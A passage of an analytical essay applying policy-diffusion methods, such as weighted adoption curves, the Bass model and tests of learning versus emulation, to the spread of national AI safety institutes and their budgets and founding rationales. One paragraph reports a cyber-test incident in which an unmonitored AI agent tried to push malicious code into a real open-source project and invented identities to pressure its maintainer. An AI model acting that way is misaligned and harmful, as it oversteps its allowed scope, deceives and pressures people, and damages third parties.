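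This is the clearest case in which a record of adoption alone would mislead. A table of arrival dates would show poor countries catching up, even though they were falling further behind in how much they used the technologies.

The conclusion depends on a model, because Comin and Mestieri estimate both quantities from the shape of each country's curve of use over time. A late arrival moves the curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. On a stretch where use grows at a constant rate, the two look identical. If use grows at rate g, a country that starts D years late with an eventual level of m has

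log u(t) = m + g · (t − D)

so a delay of D years has the same effect as lowering m by g · D. At a growth rate of 10% a year, a country that is ten years late looks exactly like one that started on time but uses the technology only 37% as much. Only the bend in the curve, as early rapid growth slows down, can tell the two apart.

The general pattern is credible because such bends appear often in two centuries of data on many technologies. Estimates for one technology in one country are less reliable, especially if the records begin long after the technology arrived.

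### Applying these methods to about a dozen institutes

The most obvious obstacle is the small number of institutes. With 2,700 hospitals, a correlation of 0.04 between two measures is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 12 institutes, the correlation would have to exceed 0.58. A researcher could detect only very strong relationships, and would have too few cases to control for national income, the size of the AI industry and ties to Britain.

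Matthews and Boehmke point out that a typical study of one policy in the American states has hundreds of state-years but only two or three dozen adoptions. Under the function rule, there are between nine and fourteen institutes. Collecting data monthly instead of yearly would add rows to the spreadsheet but no adoptions.

The institutes are also too young for the method that Comin and Mestieri used. The British institute turned three in November 2026, and the German one had been public for about three months by the start of December. An institute with a small staff may stay small or may have only begun to hire, and the series is too short to show the bend in the curve that would distinguish the two. It would help to compare institutes at the same age, such as the Canadian and British institutes in their second years, but both governments would have to publish figures for those years.

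Budgets that stay the same from year to year reduce the amount of information further. The British plan sets the same £60 million for four years in a row, so the four observations reflect a single decision. A model that treated them as independent would greatly overstate the amount of evidence. Recording the decisions themselves, such as a new spending plan or a pledge, avoids this.

The institutes also lack a natural unit like a compact or a tonne of emissions. The closest is full-time-equivalent staff, but this measures an institute's resources, whereas the weighted carbon price measures how much of the problem a policy reaches. A comparable measure for institutes would be the share of the most capable new models that each one tests before release. Nobody could calculate that share from public records, because institutes keep most of their tests private.

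Several features of these studies do work with few cases. A researcher can keep each government in the data after it founds an institute, as Boehmke and Witmer kept states after their first compact, and record every later expansion with its date. These expansions would include the AI Office's move to step 4 on the scale of legal powers and the British pledge of £120 million. Recording them adds evidence about governments that a binary count treats as finished. In an earlier draft, *Approaches to Modeling the Adoption and Modification of Policies with Multiple Components* (2007), Boehmke notes that states may take small steps when a policy's consequences or political support are uncertain. Germany's plan to begin with a virtual institute and expand it later fits that description.

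Such a record should have separate baselines for money, staff and legal powers. Most governments with an institute have given it some staff, but very few have given it power over developers. Pooling data on staff and powers without adjusting for this difference would repeat the mistake in the obesity data and make it look as though governments had copied one another's staffing and lack of powers.

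Cuts and closures also need separate treatment. Matthews and Boehmke describe a study by Lowry, who found that policy reversals spread more slowly than first adoptions and followed a national pattern. Modelling a closure as adoption in reverse would mean assuming that the same influences affect both.

With so few institutes, direct evidence of influence is more promising than a regression. Nicholson-Crotty and Carley asked American legislators and officials which other states they looked to when they considered new energy policies. The decisions of most of the state pairs they named were connected, even after the researchers accounted for shared borders and ideology. Garrett and Jansa measured how much of a state law's wording also appeared in earlier laws from other states. A small team could interview the founders of every AI safety institute and compare all the founding documents, which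 would be far harder for 2,700 hospitals.

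## What weighted curves can show about emulation and learning

Between November 2023 and December 2026, the number of governments with an AI safety institute rose from two to nine, while the institutes' total known annual budget less than doubled. This shows that most later institutes are small, but their size is weaker evidence of emulation than it seems.

### One binary and two weighted curves

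The binary curve adds a 1, aᵢ(t), for each existing institute, and a weighted curve multiplies each 1 by the institute's capacity score, cᵢ(t):

C(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t) · cᵢ(t)

The table covers the nine bodies that pass the function rule. It dates most of them from the act that created them or gave them the role, and the American one from its announcement.

| Date | Change | Binary count | Budget and staff score | Annual budgets |
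|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United States and United Kingdom | 2 | 1.12 | $77m |
| February 2024 | Japan | 3 | 1.30 | $87m |
| May 2024 | European Union and Singapore | 5 | 1.66 to 1.84 | $113m |
| November 2024 | Canada and South Korea | 7 | 1.66 to 2.20 | $120m to $130m |
| January 2025 | France | 8 | 1.66 to 2.38 | $120m to $140m |
| April 2025 | British budget rises | 8 | 1.66 to 2.38 | $141m to $161m |
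| April 2026 | British budget falls | 8 | 1.66 to 2.38 | $133m to $153m |
| June 2026 | Germany | 9 | 1.66 to 2.56 | $133m to $163m |

The budget and staff scores are the share-of-leader averages from the worked example, and they stay fixed over time. Only four institutes have one, so the lower figures give the other five a score of zero and the higher figures give them 0.18, the same as Japan's score.

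The budget column changes over time, but only Britain has a usable series. Its budget starts at about £50 million a year, rises to £66 million from April 2025 and falls to £60 million from April 2026, all converted at one exchange rate. South Korea, France and Germany have no known budget, so each is given a range of zero to $10 million. It is unclear whether India and Australia qualify under the function rule, and including both would raise the binary count to 11.

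By May 2024, both weighted measures had reached at least two-thirds of their final totals, while the binary count had reached five of its final nine. Later adoptions raised the count much more than they raised capacity.

### Why the weighted total moves

A binary curve can fall only if an institute closes. A weighted curve can also fall when an existing institute shrinks, because its change from one period to the next has three parts:

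C(t) − C(t − 1) = capacity of new institutes + change at existing ones − capacity of closed ones

Only new institutes are adoptions. They account for $43 million of the $56 million rise in known budgets over the whole period, and the larger British budget accounts for the other $13 million. In spring 2026 the count and the budget-weighted curve may have moved in opposite directions. Britain's planned budget fell by about $8 million in April, and Germany decided to create its institute in June. That decision raised the count, but total funding still fell unless the German institute has more than $8 million a year.

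A share-of-leader score can also fall simply because the leader's budget grows. If Britain spent its whole £120 million pledge in one year, every other institute's budget would be a smaller share of the British one, and the total for the four scored institutes would drop from 1.66 to 1.50, even though no institute's budget had shrunk. Dividing by the leader's figure from one fixed year prevents this.

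The same pledge is worth about $161 million, roughly as much as all nine annual budgets combined. By spending it in a year, one institute could double the budget curve even if no government set up a new institute.

This is a serious problem for a study of influence, because the dominant institute had no predecessor to follow. Britain and the United States announced theirs within a day of each other. The two institutes make up 22% of the binary count but 55% to 68% of the budgets. A researcher studying why governments followed others should treat these two as possible sources of influence and leave them out of the outcome. The curve for the seven later adopters then rises from zero to between $43 million and $73 million.

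### What learning and emulation predict

Learning and emulation lead to different expectations about when governments act, how much they spend and what they build.

| | Learning | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Adoptions follow evidence that earlier institutes work, and slow down after bad news | Adoptions follow those of respected peers, whatever the results |
| Capacity | Enough to repeat what worked elsewhere | Enough for peers to recognise the institute |
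| Design | Keeps features that worked and changes those that failed | Copies the name and visible features, even where they fit poorly |

These predictions overlap more than the table suggests, partly because a policy can succeed in several ways. *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) distinguishes success in reaching a policy's goals, in implementing it and in winning political support. It cites a study by Volden in which American states were more likely to copy children's health insurance programmes that had covered more children at low cost. In a study by Gilardi, policymakers sometimes copied a reform because it had helped the politicians who passed it win re-election. A government that created an institute after seeing Britain gain influence from hosting a summit would therefore be learning, even if it knew nothing about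 the quality of British tests.

Maggetti and Gilardi describe emulation as a shift in the burden of proof. Advocates of a new policy must justify it at first, but once it is widely accepted, opponents must explain why their country should go without it. If this happened with AI safety institutes, later governments should have needed less evidence to justify theirs.

Competition could also produce some of the same patterns. CFG attributes the spread of institutes in 2024 to each country's desire to shape international AI governance according to its own vision. A government with that aim would want to act early and might spend heavily, even without proof that an institute reduces risk.

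The similar design that Araujo and colleagues noticed does little to distinguish emulation from learning. Emulation would produce it, but governments that studied the same British example and approved of it would also create similar institutes.

### Small institutes as evidence of emulation

The simplest argument from a weighted curve is that governments which create small institutes are copying a fashion. How much a small institute shows depends on how common small institutes are under each explanation:

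P(emulation | small) = P(small | emulation) · P(emulation) / P(small)

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking emulation and learning are equally likely, and expects 70% of emulating governments and 50% of learning governments to create small institutes. Finding a small institute raises the probability of emulation only from 50% to 58%. If the figures were 90% and 10%, the probability would rise to 90%. Nobody has measured these percentages for AI safety institutes, and there are good reasons to think they are close together.

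A small state may have learned that a small institute is enough. Japan's institute, which reportedly has about 23 staff, found and corrected a misleading result in its test of GLM-5.3. By CFG's 2024 review, Singapore had probed an advanced model for weaknesses, while the much better funded AI Office had not. A government that noticed such results could reasonably decide to hire twenty people instead of a hundred.

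A government's wealth also affects its institute's budget. Mallinson and Jansa (2025) note in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* that later adopters of a policy tend to have fewer resources, which is partly why they hesitate. A falling average budget among later institutes would then reflect the smaller resources of the remaining governments, and it would be a mistake to read it as emulation. It could equally be a mistake to read a large budget as learning, since a rich government could fund a large institute for prestige, and its budget would look no different from one based on careful study of foreign results.

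The most common mistake is to take a young institute for one adopted in name only. The AI Office looked like such a case in September 2024. According to CFG, the office was created to apply the AI Act, and the European Commission gave it the duties of an institute only later, when the network was announced. More than 104 days after its launch, it had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist. The American institute had appointed its head of AI safety within 74 days, and the British one had published a progress report within 81. Two years later, the AI Office was the only institute that could compel a developer to submit a model for testing. A researcher who had coded it as emulation in 2024 because of its weak start would have had to explain how it came to have that power.

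Germany may repeat the pattern, since its government plans to expand the virtual institute in a second phase. A low score for Germany in 2026 is weak evidence about which mechanism led to the June decision.

Low capacity would be better evidence of emulation if it lasted. If an institute had published nothing and still had almost no staff after several years, in a country that could afford more, it would be hard to explain as a response to good results elsewhere. Even then, the government could have learned from those results and later lost interest.

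### Measuring success instead of size

Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles on policy diffusion from 1990 to 2012 to find out how researchers had measured each mechanism. Because some articles studied several mechanisms, the review had 152 observations. They recorded how often studies used each of six indicators.

| Indicator | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the policy | 18 | 3 | 0 |
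| Geographic proximity | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Joint membership of organisations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Similar position in a network | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Number of previous adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 47 | 51 | 23 |

Of the 47 times an indicator was used to measure learning, only 18 (38%) measured success. The other 29 measured something else, such as whether a neighbouring country had the policy. The same indicator often stood for different mechanisms, so two researchers with identical data could reach opposite conclusions. In another 31 cases, the study did not specify a mechanism.

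Maggetti and Gilardi also looked for combinations of indicators and research designs that regularly appeared with a particular mechanism. These combinations covered 41% of the observations for learning, 33% for emulation and 19% for competition. Articles published after 2008 were somewhat more consistent than earlier ones for learning and competition, but not for emulation.

One research assistant did the coding, though a check on a sample found satisfactory agreement. The articles are also at least fourteen years old. These limitations don't affect the main conclusion, which follows from the definitions. If learning means responding to the consequences of a policy elsewhere, a valid measure of learning has to include those consequences. A valid measure of emulation has to show how other governments' adoption changed what policymakers considered appropriate.

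The binary count of institutes corresponds to "number of previous adopters" in the table. Sociologists often use that number to represent pressure to conform, but Maggetti and Gilardi point out that it does not identify norms directly. Capacity scores, which are not in the table, record what governments put into their institutes. An institute with a hundred staff can still fail to find any dangerous behaviour or to persuade a developer to fix it. Putting capacity scores into the spatial lag would therefore test whether governments respond more to bigger institutes, which is a reasonable question, but it would not test whether they respond to successful ones.

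### Responding to numbers or to results

A better test would compare the influence of two things on governments that do not yet have an institute: how many others exist, and what those others have achieved. A simple version is

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α + β · N(t − 1) + γ · R(t − 1)

Here h is the probability that such a government creates an institute in year t, N is the number of existing institutes and R is their record of results. If β is positive and γ is close to zero, governments are responding to the number of institutes, which fits emulation. If γ is positive after accounting for N, they are responding to results, which fits learning.

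Published evaluations are the closest available measure of R. The table counts the separate reports on named models that coders have found so far from any institute.

| Year | Institutes at the start | Reports at the start | New institutes during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2025 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2026 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Five of the seven later adopters acted in the year that began with no reports. This is the best evidence in the dates, and it counts against learning from test results as an explanation for the early spread. It does not rule out other kinds of learning. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reported in June that the British institute had already tested five models, so governments that acted later in the year may have known about results that a count of named models misses. They could also see that Britain had successfully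 put the policy into practice by hiring experts and getting access to models.

In the rest of the table, new adoptions became rarer as institutes and reports accumulated, probably because the most interested governments had already acted. A careless analysis using the equation could instead find that institutes and reports each discouraged further adoption. N and R also rose together every year, so three years of data are too few to separate their effects.

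A report count is also a crude measure of success. A better one would record whether tests led developers to fix a weakness or a government to change a decision. Much of that evidence is private, but other governments may have seen some of it through the network. If they learned from it, a researcher who used only public reports would mistake that learning for emulation.

Bad results could help to separate emulation from learning, because results can get worse while the number of institutes keeps growing. Wählisch describes several problems that Germany could learn from. In the British institute's cyber-test accident, staff were not actively monitoring the agents, and one agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The British institute also depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and the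 American experience showed that a new administration can quickly change an institute's purpose.

If Germany is learning, its institute should differ from the British and American ones on these points. For example, it might have independent reviews of serious incidents, a fixed procedure for passing a dangerous finding to an authority that can act on it, and protected funding. If Germany is emulating, its institute should resemble them regardless. The evidence so far is mixed. Pralle and colleagues describe a purely non-regulatory mandate, as in Britain, and interest groups have defended this on practical grounds, arguing that developers cooperate more readily with a body separate from the regulators. The government also plans to have the institute assess the opportunities of advanced AI and pass security findings to business and civil society. But the institute's legal form and finances,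 which would show whether Germany had responded to the American experience, are still undecided.

### What the shape of a curve can reveal

Another approach ignores capacity and looks at the shape of the binary curve. Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, applied it to 81 policies that spread among the American states, using a model that Frank Bass published in 1969 and that researchers have used to study how new products spread. In its usual form, the model is

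dN/dt = [a + b · N(t) / M] · [M − N(t)]

N(t) is the number of adopters so far and M is the number that will eventually adopt. The constant a measures outside influence, such as a national mandate or a shocking event that every state sees at once. The constant b measures contagion, because its effect grows with the share that has already adopted. (Boushey's printed equation does not divide by M, but the estimates only make sense on this scale.)

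If *b* is zero, the curve rises fastest at the start and then flattens, like the top of an r. If *a* is zero, it forms an S. Boushey reads a high *a* as a reaction to a common stimulus, a high *b* as rapid imitation and a low *b* as gradual, considered adoption. Across the 81 policies, *a* averages 0.02 and *b* 1.03.

Motorcycle helmet laws, which spread after the federal government tied highway money to them, have the highest a, at 0.31. Amber Alerts, which publicise child abductions, have an a of zero and a b of 3.01, typical of a popular idea that states copied from one another in a few years. Restaurant smoking bans, which organised interests opposed, have an a of 0.01 and a b of only 0.19.

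A model with only outside influence and a model with only contagion fit the institute counts almost equally well. Assuming nine governments will eventually adopt, the outside-influence model (a = 1.17) and the contagion model (b = 2.34) both start at two institutes in November 2023 and reach seven in late November 2024. For mid-February 2024, the outside-influence model predicts 4.0 institutes and the contagion model predicts 3.2, while the actual number was 3. For late May, they predict 5.3 and 4.6, and the actual number was 5. The two curves are always less than one institute apart.

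An a of 1.17 would be nearly four times the highest in Boushey's sample, whereas a b of 2.34 is well within the range, which reaches 4.75. This is only weak evidence for contagion, because a minister can create an institute by decision, while most of Boushey's policies had to pass through a state legislature, so the institutes could be expected to react to a shock much faster. The estimates also depend on M, which nobody will know until the spread has stopped.

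Even a reliable estimate of b could not distinguish learning from emulation, since both are forms of contagion. Boushey uses speed to tell them apart, reasoning that weighing evidence takes longer than copying. This is plausible on average, but governments can learn quickly from one dramatic success, and a norm can take decades to spread. The sources also use the terms differently. Boushey calls the gradual process "incremental policy emulation", but it involves evaluating other states' experience, which Maggetti and Gilardi would count as learning. They count mimicking, Boushey's term for the fast process, as emulation.

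Weighted curves are even less suitable for this method. The Bass model describes a total that can only rise, so it cannot reproduce the fall in the British budget. If a researcher fitted it to the budget curve, a large British pledge would look like rapid contagion.

### Studying a spread before it has finished

Mallinson and Jansa tested how much results depend on when a researcher stops collecting data. They took 83 policies that at least 42 American states had adopted and analysed each one repeatedly. The first analysis of each policy used data up to the fifth year in which any state adopted it, and each later analysis added one more year of adoptions. This imitates researchers studying the same policy at different stages.

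The estimated influence of neighbouring states changed substantially when the data contained fewer than about 20 adoptions. With only a handful of adoptions, a few estimates were extremely large. Statistical significance was even less stable. Neighbours' adoptions had a significant effect at any stage for only 22 of the 83 policies, and for some of those the effect gained and lost significance as states were added. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, the effect was not significant with 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance at 40 and was significant again at 48.

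Part of this instability comes from the method. Mallinson and Jansa used the same set of explanatory variables for every policy and do not claim that the models are right for any single policy. A study designed around one policy might produce steadier results, but the results of such studies have changed in the same way. An early analysis by Hannah and Mallinson found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers added later adoptions.

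The early result may still have been right despite such a change, because the reasons for adopting a policy can shift as it spreads. In Mallinson and Jansa's account, well-connected governments try a new idea first, regional and ideological leaders bring in others, and pressure to conform matters more for sceptical governments that adopt late. An analysis of the first few adopters would then describe only them. If AI safety institutes spread the same way, emulation should become more important over time, and data from 2024 would understate its eventual importance.

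Mallinson and Jansa have seen early studies with only 8 to 12 adoptions out of a possible 50. The institutes are in the same position, with nine adoptions under the function rule. Boushey's sample required at least ten, so it would have excluded them. Mallinson and Jansa still name AI policy as a subject worth studying throughout its spread, and warn that studying only completed cases would bias the field towards policies that succeeded. They advise researchers to state how far the spread has gone and not to draw general conclusions from an unfinished one.

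A simple calculation shows how little nine cases allow. Suppose interviews enabled a researcher to classify each of the seven later adopters as responding mainly to results or mainly to numbers. If the two were equally likely, the chance that at least six of the seven would come out as responding to results is

(7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 8 / 128 = 6.25%

which misses the usual 5% threshold. All seven would have to agree. But if results really drove three-quarters of such decisions, all seven would agree only 13% of the time, so the study would usually miss a strong tendency. And this assumes that the seven decisions were independent, when the whole question is whether governments influenced one another.

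### The reasons governments gave

Founding documents cannot settle the question either, but they contain evidence about motives that curves lack. Gilardi and Wasserfallen argue that much diffusion research portrays policymakers as weighing the consequences of foreign policies and gives little attention to politics. The papers on Japan, Singapore and India contain much about politics and little about the results of foreign policies.

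Japan's decision came too early for its government to have learned from any institute's tests. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the plan in December 2023, a month after the British and American launches. According to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*, he explained that "international awareness of AI safety has been growing" and said that Japan needed an organisation to study evaluation methods and create standards. When the institute opened, the economy ministry (METI) gave a similar reason. Its *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) presents the institute as a response to "growing international interests" and names the British and American institutes as partners, but does not mention anything they had achieved.

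Japan also had its own agenda, so this may not be only emulation. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) traces its origin both to the British summit and to the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in May 2023 and produced international guiding principles and a code of conduct. Because the Japanese government had helped write rules for advanced AI, it had a practical reason to want a body that could test such systems. It may have used the British example as a model for something it already wanted to do.

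Singapore had the capacity before it had an AI safety institute. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) announced the Digital Trust Centre on 1 June 2022, before ChatGPT existed and well before any government had an AI safety institute. One of the centre's stated aims is to strengthen the country's status as a "trusted hub in the digital economy". Attracting digital business is closer to competition than to learning or emulation. NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the designation to 22 May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit.

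The budget curve adds $7.7 million for Singapore on that date. If the money came from the centre's 2022 set-up grant, the designation added a role and a title but no new funds, and the rise in the curve reflects a decision made two years earlier for another purpose. In that case, the size of the budget doesn't help explain why Singapore accepted the role. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes its purpose as helping to fill gaps in the global science of AI safety, which would be a sensible goal for a small institute that had looked at what others were doing.

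India's institute looks the least like a copy. Mohanty and Bharadwaj called the early spread the "Bletchley effect" and argued that an institute would keep India involved in international discussions, including the next summit in France. They also expected it to build testing expertise and help India avoid burdensome regulation. Wanting to stay involved in those discussions fits emulation, but Mohanty and Bharadwaj were outside experts making a case, and the government gave different reasons.

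A member of India's parliament asked whether the planned institute would be an adviser and not a regulator. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, did not say in his answer in December 2024. He said officials had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies about the institute's scope and operating model. Most of his answer was about the national AI programme, including its aim of making India a global leader and India's place in international rankings.

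The announcement followed on 30 January 2025. Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025) describes a hub that works with universities and companies, and research that uses Indian data and suits the country's languages and cultures. The first eight projects cover subjects such as bias, privacy and algorithm auditing. The release does not mention a foreign institute. In March 2026, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, still described this structure.

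Learning predicts a design fitted to local needs, unlike the pattern among American hospitals, where late adopters tended to follow the standard form. Domestic politics alone could also produce such a design. The Indian government chose its eight projects before it announced the institute, so the institute may have given an existing programme an internationally recognised name. In either case, India would add very little to a weighted curve.

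Governments choose the reasons they give in public statements like these partly for how they sound. A ministry may name the British institute out of respect for a partner, or leave it out to present the idea as its own. Records made before the decision would be better evidence. The minutes of India's consultation, for example, could show whether anyone asked what the British institute's tests had found, or only which other countries had an institute.
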